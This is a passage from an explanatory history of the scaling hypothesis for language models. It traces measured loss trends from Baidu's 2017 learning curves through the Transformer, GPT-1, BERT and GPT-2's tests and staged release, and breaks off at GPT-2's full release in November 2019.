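# The scaling hypothesis for language models, 2017 to 2026, and why the public was slow to recognise it

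## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that language models become steadily and broadly more capable as their developers train them with more parameters, more text and more computation. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one.

In 2020 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, called the idea so unpopular that few organisations were likely to change their research plans because of it. In 2026 Beren, a researcher who trains language models, wrote in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that people often find scaling laws "obvious and almost trivial", and that the whole AI industry now rests on them. New evidence explains much of that change. But people have also used "scaling works" to mean three claims of very different strength,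 and those who disagreed about it often had different claims in mind.

### How a language model learns

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, which a separate program called the tokenizer produces by splitting up the text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

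Nobody has to label the training text by hand, because the right answer is the token that comes next. The training program measures how much probability the model gave to that token, shifts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly in the direction that would have raised it, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Kaplan and colleagues, who worked mostly at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their full dataset held about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Nearly all their models were Transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models have used since.

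Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a Transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text: two to make the prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 1.5 billion parameters therefore needs about 9 billion operations per token, and a single pass through 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. With a fixed compute budget, training a bigger model means using less text, and how best to split the budget became a research question.

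### Loss and perplexity

The standard score for a language model is its loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model sees it one word at a time and gives the correct next words these probabilities:

| Text so far | Correct next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
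|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The loss is the average of the last column, about 1.46. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 4.3, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely options. A program that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of about 10.8. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0.

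No model will reach a loss of 0 on real text, because a phrase like "I really like" can continue in many ways. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that their trends would have to flatten at some level above 0. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay from November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that this level is still unknown.

Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data so that a model cannot score well by having memorised it. A low loss still shows only that the model predicts that text well. Google DeepMind researchers said in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

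It is also easy to make mistakes when comparing losses, most simply by mixing units. Some authors use natural logarithms, which give a loss in nats, and others use base 2, which gives bits. The loss in the example above is 1.46 nats, or 2.11 bits. Gwern seems to have mixed the two units when comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). Gwern concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the first figure is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10 and the second comes from a formula in natural-log units. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.30, so the fall is about a quarter.

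Per-token losses are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.1, while another splits it into "choco" and "late" and gives these probabilities of 0.125 and 0.8. The product is also 0.1, so the models predict the word equally well, but the first has a loss of 2.30 per token and the second 1.15. According to the AI commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that laboratories may have to report bits per byte of text instead. Microsoft could place its own model on OpenAI's scale in November 2026 only because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test data.

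The choice of text matters just as much. OpenAI measures its recent losses, which start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, on its internal codebase, so they cannot be compared with losses on web pages. Anthropic uses different data from OpenAI. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves.

### What a power law is

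Two quantities follow a power law if multiplying one by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, whatever its original size. In symbols, a power law is $y = a x^k$, and taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log y = \log a + k \log x$, which is the equation of a straight line. As Foster shows in *LLM Scaling Laws*, researchers therefore plot these relations on logarithmic axes and look for a straight line.

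Language model loss followed this pattern over a very wide range. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues published, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, given enough training text. Ten doublings, which make the model about a thousand times larger, reduce the loss to roughly 59 per cent of its starting value, and halving it takes a model about 9,000 times larger. These gains are small for the increase in size, but their regularity made the result valuable. A laboratory could train a series of small, cheap models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

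### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is training on a very large body of text, and it produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, a base model may well produce more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. One way to get useful work out of it is few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples into the input and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters.

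Further training can make a model easier to use. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model to do what users ask, using examples written by people and people's ratings of its answers. In a reinforcement learning stage, they reward it for success, such as solving a mathematics problem correctly or writing a program that passes its tests. Raschka summarises the process by saying that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

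The loss figures in this history describe the pretrained model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. He values it as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It does not measure anything the model gains later from reinforcement learning.

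### Three claims under one name

The narrowest claim is that loss falls predictably as scale increases. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* defines a scaling law as an equation for how a model's test loss decreases as some quantity, such as compute, increases. This is a claim about a measurement, and anyone with enough computers can check it. Sam Bowman, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2023), described the things these laws predict as "coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be.

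The scaling hypothesis goes further and holds that as scale pushes the loss down, the model gets better at a broad range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for. The main argument for this is about what a model still has to learn once it can make the easy predictions, and Gwern sets it out in bits per character. A program guessing at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings that down to about 5, and learning spelling brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words go together gets it below 3. At around 2 bits the model's sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a few lines of its output can pass for human writing.

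After that the gains are tiny, and they come from harder material. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" for a woman called Janelle loses less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that always picks "she". Keeping track of which people in a story have died reduces the loss by far less still. Gwern estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. The gap between a good model and people is largely in predictions that depend on causes, motives and common sense, so a model that closed it would have to handle those somehow.

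Gwern also saw that the argument shows what a model with a low enough loss must be able to do, but not whether any real model will reach that loss. There might not be enough text in the world, the models might need to be impossibly large, or the architecture might stall at surface patterns. A straight line on a graph makes a stall less likely within the measured range, but it doesn't show which abilities will appear at which point on the line. Pachocki, who believes that falling loss produces new abilities, concedes that it was not clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at the levels where they did. The commentator thezvi is more doubtful, arguing that although lower loss and better mathematics have arrived together, everything at these companies has been improving at once, so the correlation is weak evidence of cause.

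Some of Kaplan's 2026 figures, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), show why the law and the hypothesis need separate evidence. They compare OpenAI models' pretraining losses with their scores on a general index of ability. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, as the hypothesis predicts. But o3, a model with heavy reinforcement learning, scored 149 with a loss of 0.902, almost the same as GPT-4o's. Lower loss can bring more ability, but ability can also rise substantially with almost no change in loss, so the gains since 2024 cannot all be credited to larger pretraining runs.

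The strong scaling hypothesis is the most ambitious of the three. In Gwern's version, once researchers have a simple architecture that scales well, they can train ever larger networks, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge without any new fundamental idea, up to human-level general ability. Gwern contrasts this with a "weak" version, attributed to DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory. In the weak version, each component of an intelligent system will need to be very large, but researchers still have to invent the components one by one. This view is compatible with all published scaling laws.

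In *When will language models be good enough?*, Colin Raffel grants that scaling laws provide "some scientific basis" for predictions of superhuman ability, but he questions whether further scaling will be worth the money. He points out that airliners still look much like the Boeing 747 and that supersonic travel never caught on, largely because flying that fast cost too much for what passengers gained. Loss could keep falling as the scaling laws predict for as long as people paid for larger models, and the strong hypothesis could still fail because they stopped paying.

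Reinforcement learning makes the strong hypothesis awkward to test, because the same result can count for or against it depending on how it is read. If it means that predicting text at sufficient scale is enough, the successes of models like o3 don't confirm it, because they also needed reinforcement learning. Gwern's looser wording, which describes optimising a large network for "all the tasks & data", leaves room for reinforcement learning as one more thing to scale.

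### Three groups of people

Three groups came to accept these claims at different times. One was the small set of researchers who bet on scale. In 2020 Gwern gave Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI as examples, and compared the company to a startup that thinks it knows an important secret. These researchers were acting on something close to the strong hypothesis when the evidence supported only part of the narrowest claim.

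Other researchers had access to the same papers, but Gwern thought that neither DeepMind nor Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory at the time, shared OpenAI's belief, and he found open disdain for it among machine learning researchers online. Accepting the scaling laws as sound measurements did not require any particular view about intelligence, so a researcher could accept them years before taking either hypothesis seriously.

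The public did not follow loss curves. It could judge ability, but only in systems it could see or use. Gwern noticed that GPT-3 drew some public attention only after OpenAI let a limited number of people try it. So the public encountered the middle claim first, through a product, without seeing the measurements behind it. Those measurements date back to a 2017 paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu.

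## 2017 and 2018: the first measured trends and the first GPT

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, noticed before the Baidu researchers did that more text makes a language program better. Their 2001 paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested programs that chose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Researchers usually trained such programs on a million words or fewer, but Banko and Brill used up to a billion. All four of their methods were still improving at the largest size, and Banko and Brill suggested that the field reconsider how much it spent on better algorithms rather than on more text.

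In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google, in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, counted short word sequences in up to 2 trillion tokens of text to help a translation system pick natural-sounding sentences. They estimated the probability of rare sequences with a crude shortcut called Stupid Backoff, which came closer to the best careful method as they used more text. In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google Brain trained neural networks on a benchmark of about a billion words. Their best single network had about a billion parameters and lowered the best perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0. The largest networks that fitted in a chip's memory did best.

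Few people took these results as signs of a general law. Each one concerned a single task with its own measure of success, and researchers disagreed about the shape of the curves. A Google team that studied image recognition in 2017 concluded that accuracy rose logarithmically with the amount of data, which differs from a power law.

Theory did not help much either. Mathematicians had predicted that error would fall as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times as much data halves the error, as in opinion polls. Real systems improved far more slowly. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues noted that Banko and Brill's errors also seemed to follow a power law. They wrote that the field had yet to conclude that such laws hold across most of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many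 layers, and set out to test whether they do.

### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field they took a recent, successful neural network design and divided its training data into portions, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They then trained networks of various sizes on each portion and kept the network with the lowest error on held-out data. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the graphics chips that most laboratories use to train neural networks.

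Changing the network's size was essential, because a network that stays the same size runs out of capacity. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours. When Hestness and colleagues kept the best network at each data size, the results followed a long straight line on logarithmic axes:

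$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, $\varepsilon$ is the error on held-out data, $\alpha$ sets the height of the line and $\beta$ is its slope. The exponent $\beta$ is negative because error falls as data grows. The last column below gives the increase in data that would halve the error if the line continued.

| Task | Training data | Exponent $\beta$ | Extra data to halve the error |
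|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.1 to 40 per cent of the Billion Word dataset | −0.0656 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01 to 4 per cent of the same dataset | −0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| German-to-English translation | up to about 130 million tokens in each language | −0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition | up to 11,940 hours of audio | −0.299 | about 10 times |
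| Image recognition | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | −0.309 | about 9 times |

For the two language modelling tasks, the "error" is the loss. Hestness and colleagues called these their most robust results, but they also had the shallowest slopes. Doubling the training text lowered the word-level loss by only about 4.5 per cent, and they concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy". The slope depends partly on the measure, so comparisons between fields need some care. For example, the same image networks had an exponent of −0.309 when only the top answer counted, and −0.488 when the right answer could be anywhere in the top five.

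The slope hardly changed when the researchers changed the design of the network. Most of their word models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. An LSTM with four layers did about 1.5 per cent worse than one with two, but both improved at the same rate as the data grew. So did a recurrent highway network, a quite different design. Switching to another training procedure lowered the loss of the character models by about 5 per cent but barely changed the slope. Hestness and colleagues had found no way to make the slope steeper, but thought the gains would be "immense" if anyone did.

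They divided the learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, as their image networks did with fewer than about 25 examples per class. With more data, it enters the power-law region, where each further example helps by a predictable amount. In the last region, that of irreducible error, mislabelled examples and inherent unpredictability prevent further improvement. They had reached this region only in toy problems, so they could not say where it would begin for language.

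The word models began to drift above the trend line at 10 per cent of the dataset, and the character models at 2 per cent. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of bad settings and searched for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. They may well have been right, because large networks are harder to train. But this step deserves some suspicion, since a team that expects a straight line and retunes whenever the results depart from it would be slow to notice a real bend.

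### What the curves could forecast

A laboratory could use the curves to estimate the result of a large training run from small ones. It could also compare designs on small datasets, because a design that was ahead on a small dataset should stay ahead by the same proportion on a large one.

Hestness and colleagues could also forecast the best network size. For word models, the best number of parameters grew as the data to the power 0.69, so doubling the text called for about 1.6 times as many parameters. They pointed out that one could combine the two curves to estimate the compute needed for a target accuracy. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, it grows as the data to the power 1.69, so loss falls as compute to the power −0.039. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 9 per cent.

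They advised chip designers to use such estimates to decide which features were worth building. In their own largest experiments, some networks were too big for a GPU's memory, and the longest training runs took six weeks.

All of these forecasts were about error on the task the network was trained on. Hestness and colleagues did not ask whether a language model with a lower loss would be better at anything else. Their evidence therefore supported the narrowest claim, that loss falls predictably with scale, but did not bear on the scaling hypothesis itself. Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* still describes their paper as arguably the start of modern scaling-law research.

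### Why the Transformer suited large numbers of chips

Baidu's language experiments used LSTMs, which must process one word before starting the next, so a passage of 500 words takes 500 steps. Extra chips can process other passages at the same time, but they cannot reduce the number of steps each passage takes.

In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer. It removes the chain by letting every token look directly at the others. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes three further vectors from it: a query, which stands for what the token is looking for, a key, which stands for what it offers to others, and a value, which holds the information it will pass on. Take the word "it" in "The dog chased the ball until it burst". The model multiplies the query for "it" with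 the key of each earlier word to get a score, and a well-trained model will give "ball" a high one. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values, so the new vector for "it" consists largely of information about the ball. In symbols, with all the queries, keys and values stacked into tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

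Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of each key, keeps them from becoming too large, and the softmax function then turns them into weights. A small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the model repeats these steps over many layers.

During training the full passage is already known, so the model can predict the next token at every position at once. A mask hides the later tokens from each position so the model can't copy the answer, and a single pass over 500 tokens gives 500 predictions. Nearly all the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. GPUs do this very quickly, and engineers can divide the tables among several chips. However, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the passage length.

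Vaswani and colleagues designed the Transformer for translation. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat all earlier results on a standard English-to-German test. They did not measure a scaling law, but their design allowed laboratories to make good use of more chips.

### From the sentiment neuron to BERT

Meanwhile, OpenAI had found a hint that predicting text could teach a network something it wasn't explicitly trained to learn. In April 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz (formerly of Google) and Ilya Sutskever published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a type of LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four GPUs.

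They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal state to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. It reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on a standard test, against 90.2 per cent for the previous best system, and needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat all earlier results. A single unit, the "sentiment neuron", held most of the information the classifier used. When the researchers fixed this unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews. The network probably learned to track sentiment because a reviewer's opinion helps to predict the next words. The experiment showed that training a network to predict text could produce one useful ability, but the network did much worse on text unlike reviews, and it remained unclear how many other abilities would emerge this way.

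In June 2018 Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues applied the idea to the Transformer. Their model, now known as GPT-1, had 117 million parameters in 12 layers. They first trained it to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure stories. This pretraining took about a month on one machine with eight GPUs. They then fine-tuned the model by training it a little further on labelled examples of each test task. It set new records on 9 of 12 datasets, which tested skills such as question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without pretraining the average score dropped by 14.8 per cent.

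In the same paper, Radford and colleagues also tested GPT-1 on several tasks without fine-tuning, a smaller experiment that looks more important in hindsight. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability as the next word. The scores were well below those of the fine-tuned model, but they rose steadily during pretraining. In its public announcement of GPT-1 in June 2018, OpenAI also stated that lower loss had gone together with better results on the test tasks, and that there was significant room for improvement with more compute and data.

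Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that GPT-1 had trained on something like a billion words of fan fiction, and that getting better at predicting such stories did not carry over well to other text. In his account, broad abilities began to appear only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a much wider range of web pages.

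Google responded to GPT-1 in October 2018 with BERT, a Transformer that Jacob Devlin and colleagues trained on the same kind of books plus English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words. The training program hides 15 per cent of the tokens, and the model guesses them from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. This makes BERT well suited to analysing text but poor at writing it, so it is not a language model in the sense that GPT-1 is.

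The larger of BERT's two versions had 340 million parameters. After fine-tuning, it set records on 11 tasks and scored 80.5 per cent on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests on which GPT-1 had scored 72.8. Devlin and colleagues also compared several model sizes and found that the larger ones did better on all four tasks they checked, including one with only 3,600 labelled training examples. This contradicted the common expectation that a huge network would memorise so small a set. They released the trained models, and many researchers then used BERT as a starting point for their own tasks.

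### How fast compute was growing

GPT-1 took little compute compared with what some laboratories were already using for other kinds of AI. *AI and Compute*, an OpenAI analysis published by Amodei and Danny Hernandez in May 2018, estimated the compute behind the best-known AI results since 2012. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each nearly 10<sup>20</sup> operations. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, the 2012 image recogniser that made deep learning popular, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of late 2017. It had doubled every 3.4 months (3.5 in the first version). At the two-year doubling time usually associated with computer chips, it would have grown about sevenfold.

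Chips had improved, but most of the growth came from laboratories spending more to use more of them at once. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could continue for a few years, because they estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars.

Compute did not keep growing at that pace. In a 2022 report also titled *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that nobody could sustain such rapid growth for long. They put the compute of one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times that of the 2012 system. That is only double OpenAI's figure for late 2017, over two years earlier.

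By OpenAI's own estimate, GPT-1 took about one petaflop/s-day of compute, while AlphaGo Zero took well over a thousand. For language models, this gap mattered more than the total, because it meant that a laboratory could train a far larger model without breaking any record for compute. *AI and Compute* did not show that doing so would be worthwhile, because the amount of compute laboratories used is not reliable evidence of what they achieved with it.

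### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei had his own reasons to think it would be. At Baidu he was the first-named author on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser whose errors fell as a power law of its training data. Hestness and colleagues later used the same design for their speech curves. At OpenAI he set out his view in an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". For years outsiders knew of it only through his and his colleagues' recollections.

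Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the hypothesis was not about language models in particular, and that clever new methods matter much less than researchers like to think. He recalled listing seven things that do matter:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which needs to cover a broad range
4. how long the training lasts
5. a training goal that can keep growing with scale, such as predicting text or earning a reward
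6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable enough for training to run smoothly.

In October 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose published the first 10 pages of an essay by Amodei, which runs to more than 25 pages, in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei compared building intelligence to making snowflakes. Nobody can assemble a snowflake from bits of ice with tweezers, but one will form in a chamber under the right conditions. In the analogy, the laws of physics stand for the training target, the raw material for compute, and the size of the chamber for the number of parameters. Temperature, pressure and humidity stand for normalisation and the shape of the network, and the waiting time for the quantity of experience. This agrees well with the 2026 list, except that the list leaves out parameters. Elsewhere in the essay Amodei mentioned a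 "rich environment", but the snowflake passage has no clear counterpart to broad data, which he now uses to explain why GPT-2 did better than GPT-1.

It is not certain when Amodei wrote the document. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but said in the same answer that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document. OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He also said that Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which appeared in March 2019, came "a couple years later", which fits 2017 better. Roose also dates the document to 2017, before GPT-1. Amodei may have meant the GPT-1 project rather than its release, since he also spoke of Radford "doing GPT-1" in 2017.

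The order affects how much credit the document deserves as a prediction. In 2017 there was little evidence about language beyond the sentiment neuron, so Amodei would have been generalising from speech and a few other fields. By the summer of 2018 he would have known GPT-1's results.

Several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the document convinced them that scale mattered more than they had thought, and Roose credits it with leading OpenAI to scale up its language models. These accounts rest on memories of a bet that paid off, and people tend to remember such bets as clearer and more decisive than they were. Amodei describes more doubt. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he gave it about a 50 per cent chance of leading where he hoped. At the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he could not "overemphasize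 how unlikely it seemed at the time".

### What a reader could have concluded by the end of 2018

Amodei's document was not public, but most of the evidence for it was. A well-informed outsider could reasonably have expected the loss of language models to keep falling predictably as training data grew by at least another factor of ten or so. BERT and GPT-1 gave good reason to think that pretraining on raw text would help with almost any language task, and that larger models would help more. The outsider could also have worked out that language models had used only a small fraction of the compute that laboratories could buy.

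It was much harder to see what any of this would lead to. Applying Baidu's word-level exponent to the best single network of 2016, which had a perplexity of 30, suggests that a thousand times as much text would cut the loss by about 36 per cent and bring the perplexity down to roughly 9. That estimate is crude because the two teams used different vocabularies, but the bigger difficulty was that nobody knew what a program with a perplexity of 9 would be able to do. Baidu's result could just as easily have seemed discouraging, since it implied that halving the loss would take tens of thousands of times more data.

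Even people who wrote about the research could get the shape of the curve wrong. Adrian Colyer, who summarised computer science papers for a large technical readership, covered Baidu's paper in March 2018 in a post also titled *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018). He wrote that more data puts the field on "an exponential path of improvement". A commenter objected that a power law with such a small exponent means the opposite, because each further gain requires more data than the last, and Colyer agreed that his sentence made no sense.

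The published evidence was also incomplete. Baidu had measured smooth scaling curves over a wide range, but for recurrent networks that each did a single task. OpenAI and Google had shown that one Transformer could be useful for many tasks, but had tried only a few sizes and relied on fine-tuning for their best results. Nobody had yet published the loss of one Transformer design at many sizes, as Kaplan and colleagues would in January 2020, or shown a model doing a wide range of tasks from pretraining alone.

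## 2019: GPT-2 and a release the public noticed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a Transformer much like GPT-1, with about 13 times as many parameters. It made the general news, largely because OpenAI refused to release it. Fewer people noticed that OpenAI had trained models of four sizes and tested them all on tasks they had not been trained for. This was a more direct test of the scaling hypothesis than anything in the Baidu or GPT-1 papers.

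### Four models and one broad dataset

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave their models 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest matched GPT-1 and the next matched the larger version of BERT. (OpenAI later restated the three smaller sizes as 124, 355 and 774 million.)

Earlier language models had mostly learned from one kind of text, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted as much variety as possible. They first tried Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but found much of it unintelligible. So they used Reddit votes as a filter and collected the pages behind 45 million links that had earned at least three points. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, which many standard tests draw on, their dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents,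 or 40 gigabytes of text.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, gave a theoretical reason to expect that predicting varied text would teach a model to do tasks. People often carry out small tasks in writing. One page in WebText contained the remark that "perfume" sounds better in French, followed by "parfum", and a model that predicts "parfum" there has translated a word. Training a model specifically to translate means teaching it to predict the translation from the original. Pretraining teaches it to predict every token, including the translation. A model with the lowest possible loss on such text would therefore also be as good as possible at the tasks in it. But no real model reaches the lowest possible loss, and in OpenAI's early experiments models learned tasks this way much more slowly than they did from labelled examples.

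Amodei stressed to Patel that the aim was to show the model enough variety to handle cases it had not seen, not every way of putting words together. He remembered giving GPT-2 a list of house prices and floor areas, and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a straight line to the numbers. It did this badly, but it had never seen that exact exercise.

The experiments only partly test his account. The smallest GPT-2 was the size of GPT-1, and without further training it beat the previous records on a test of filling gaps in children's books, so model size alone cannot explain the improvement. But WebText was more than ten times larger than GPT-1's collection of books. Radford and colleagues did not train a model on an equally large body of fiction, which would have separated the effect of variety from that of quantity.

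### How the results changed with size

Radford and colleagues called their tests "zero-shot", meaning the models had not been trained on the tasks. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after an article and let the model continue. For translation and factual questions, they put worked examples in the input, which researchers now call few-shot prompting.

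| Parameters | Guessing the last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | Choosing a missing noun in a children's book | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | Perplexity on the Billion Word dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% | 87.7% | 37.5 | 75.2 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 92.4% | 26.4 | 55.7 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 93.5% | 22.1 | 44.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 93.3% | 17.5 | 42.2 |
| Previous record | 59.2% | 85.7% | 18.3 | 21.8 |

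"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes the improvement as "log-linear", meaning that each doubling of the model's size adds about the same amount to its score. That is generous, since each doubling added about 6 percentage points on LAMBADA at the small end and 3 at the large end, and scores on the noun test stopped improving. The loss was more regular. On the Wikipedia articles, each doubling multiplied it by about 0.94 on average, close to the 0.95 that Kaplan and colleagues found a year later on other text. GPT-2 remained far behind the record on the Billion Word dataset, probably in part because the dataset's makers had shuffled its sentences, which leaves a model no context from earlier sentences.

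The largest model did worse on more practical tasks:

- **Reading comprehension.** It scored 55 on a test where people score 89. That matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples, but it often just answered a "who" question with some name from the document.
- **Summaries.** It barely beat a program that picked three sentences at random.
- **Translation.** From French into English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. Radford and colleagues were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.
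- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1 per cent correctly. Radford took the same test and got 14 out of 100, or 17 by his own more generous count.

The factual questions show the effect of model size most clearly. The smallest model did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, which gets at most 1 per cent right. The largest model got 5.3 times as many right as the smallest. Anyone testing only the smallest model would have concluded that reading the web does not teach a model to answer questions.

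Radford and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the tests. On average, 3.2 per cent of the eight-word sequences in the test texts also appeared in WebText, which is less than the overlap between those tests and their own training data. The largest model predicted its training text only slightly better than held-out text, which suggests it was still too small to capture all the patterns in WebText.

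"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the GPT-2 paper, linked its results to the Baidu work of Hestness and colleagues, and suggested that similar trends held for separate tasks and continued past a billion parameters. This was evidence that lower loss brings broader ability, but it came from four models, the results were noisy, and the paper called GPT-2's performance on these tasks "far from use-able".

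### Nine months from announcement to full release

In February OpenAI released only the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and WebText. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the model, but hoped to give researchers time to discuss the risks before many did.

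Most academic language researchers thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity, according to Howard (2019) in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. VentureBeat reported that Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, thought withholding the model hurt students and the academics with the fewest resources, and would do little to stop malicious people from building their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without publishing a detailed analysis or letting academics check them.

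These objections partly conflict. If GPT-2 was nothing special, students lost little by not having it, so Anandkumar's complaint makes sense only if the model was worth studying.

In May OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter model, reasoning that many groups could already train one as good. It adopted the name "staged release" for this approach and began sharing the two larger models with selected partners. The developer Adam King then put the newly released models on a website, TalkToTransformer, where anyone could type an opening and read the model's continuation.

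The 774-million-parameter model followed in August. By then more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Researchers at Cornell University had also tested GPT-2's news articles on readers, after a person had picked out the better samples as a propagandist would. In one group, 72 per cent of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*.

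On 5 November OpenAI released the full model and reported what it had learned:

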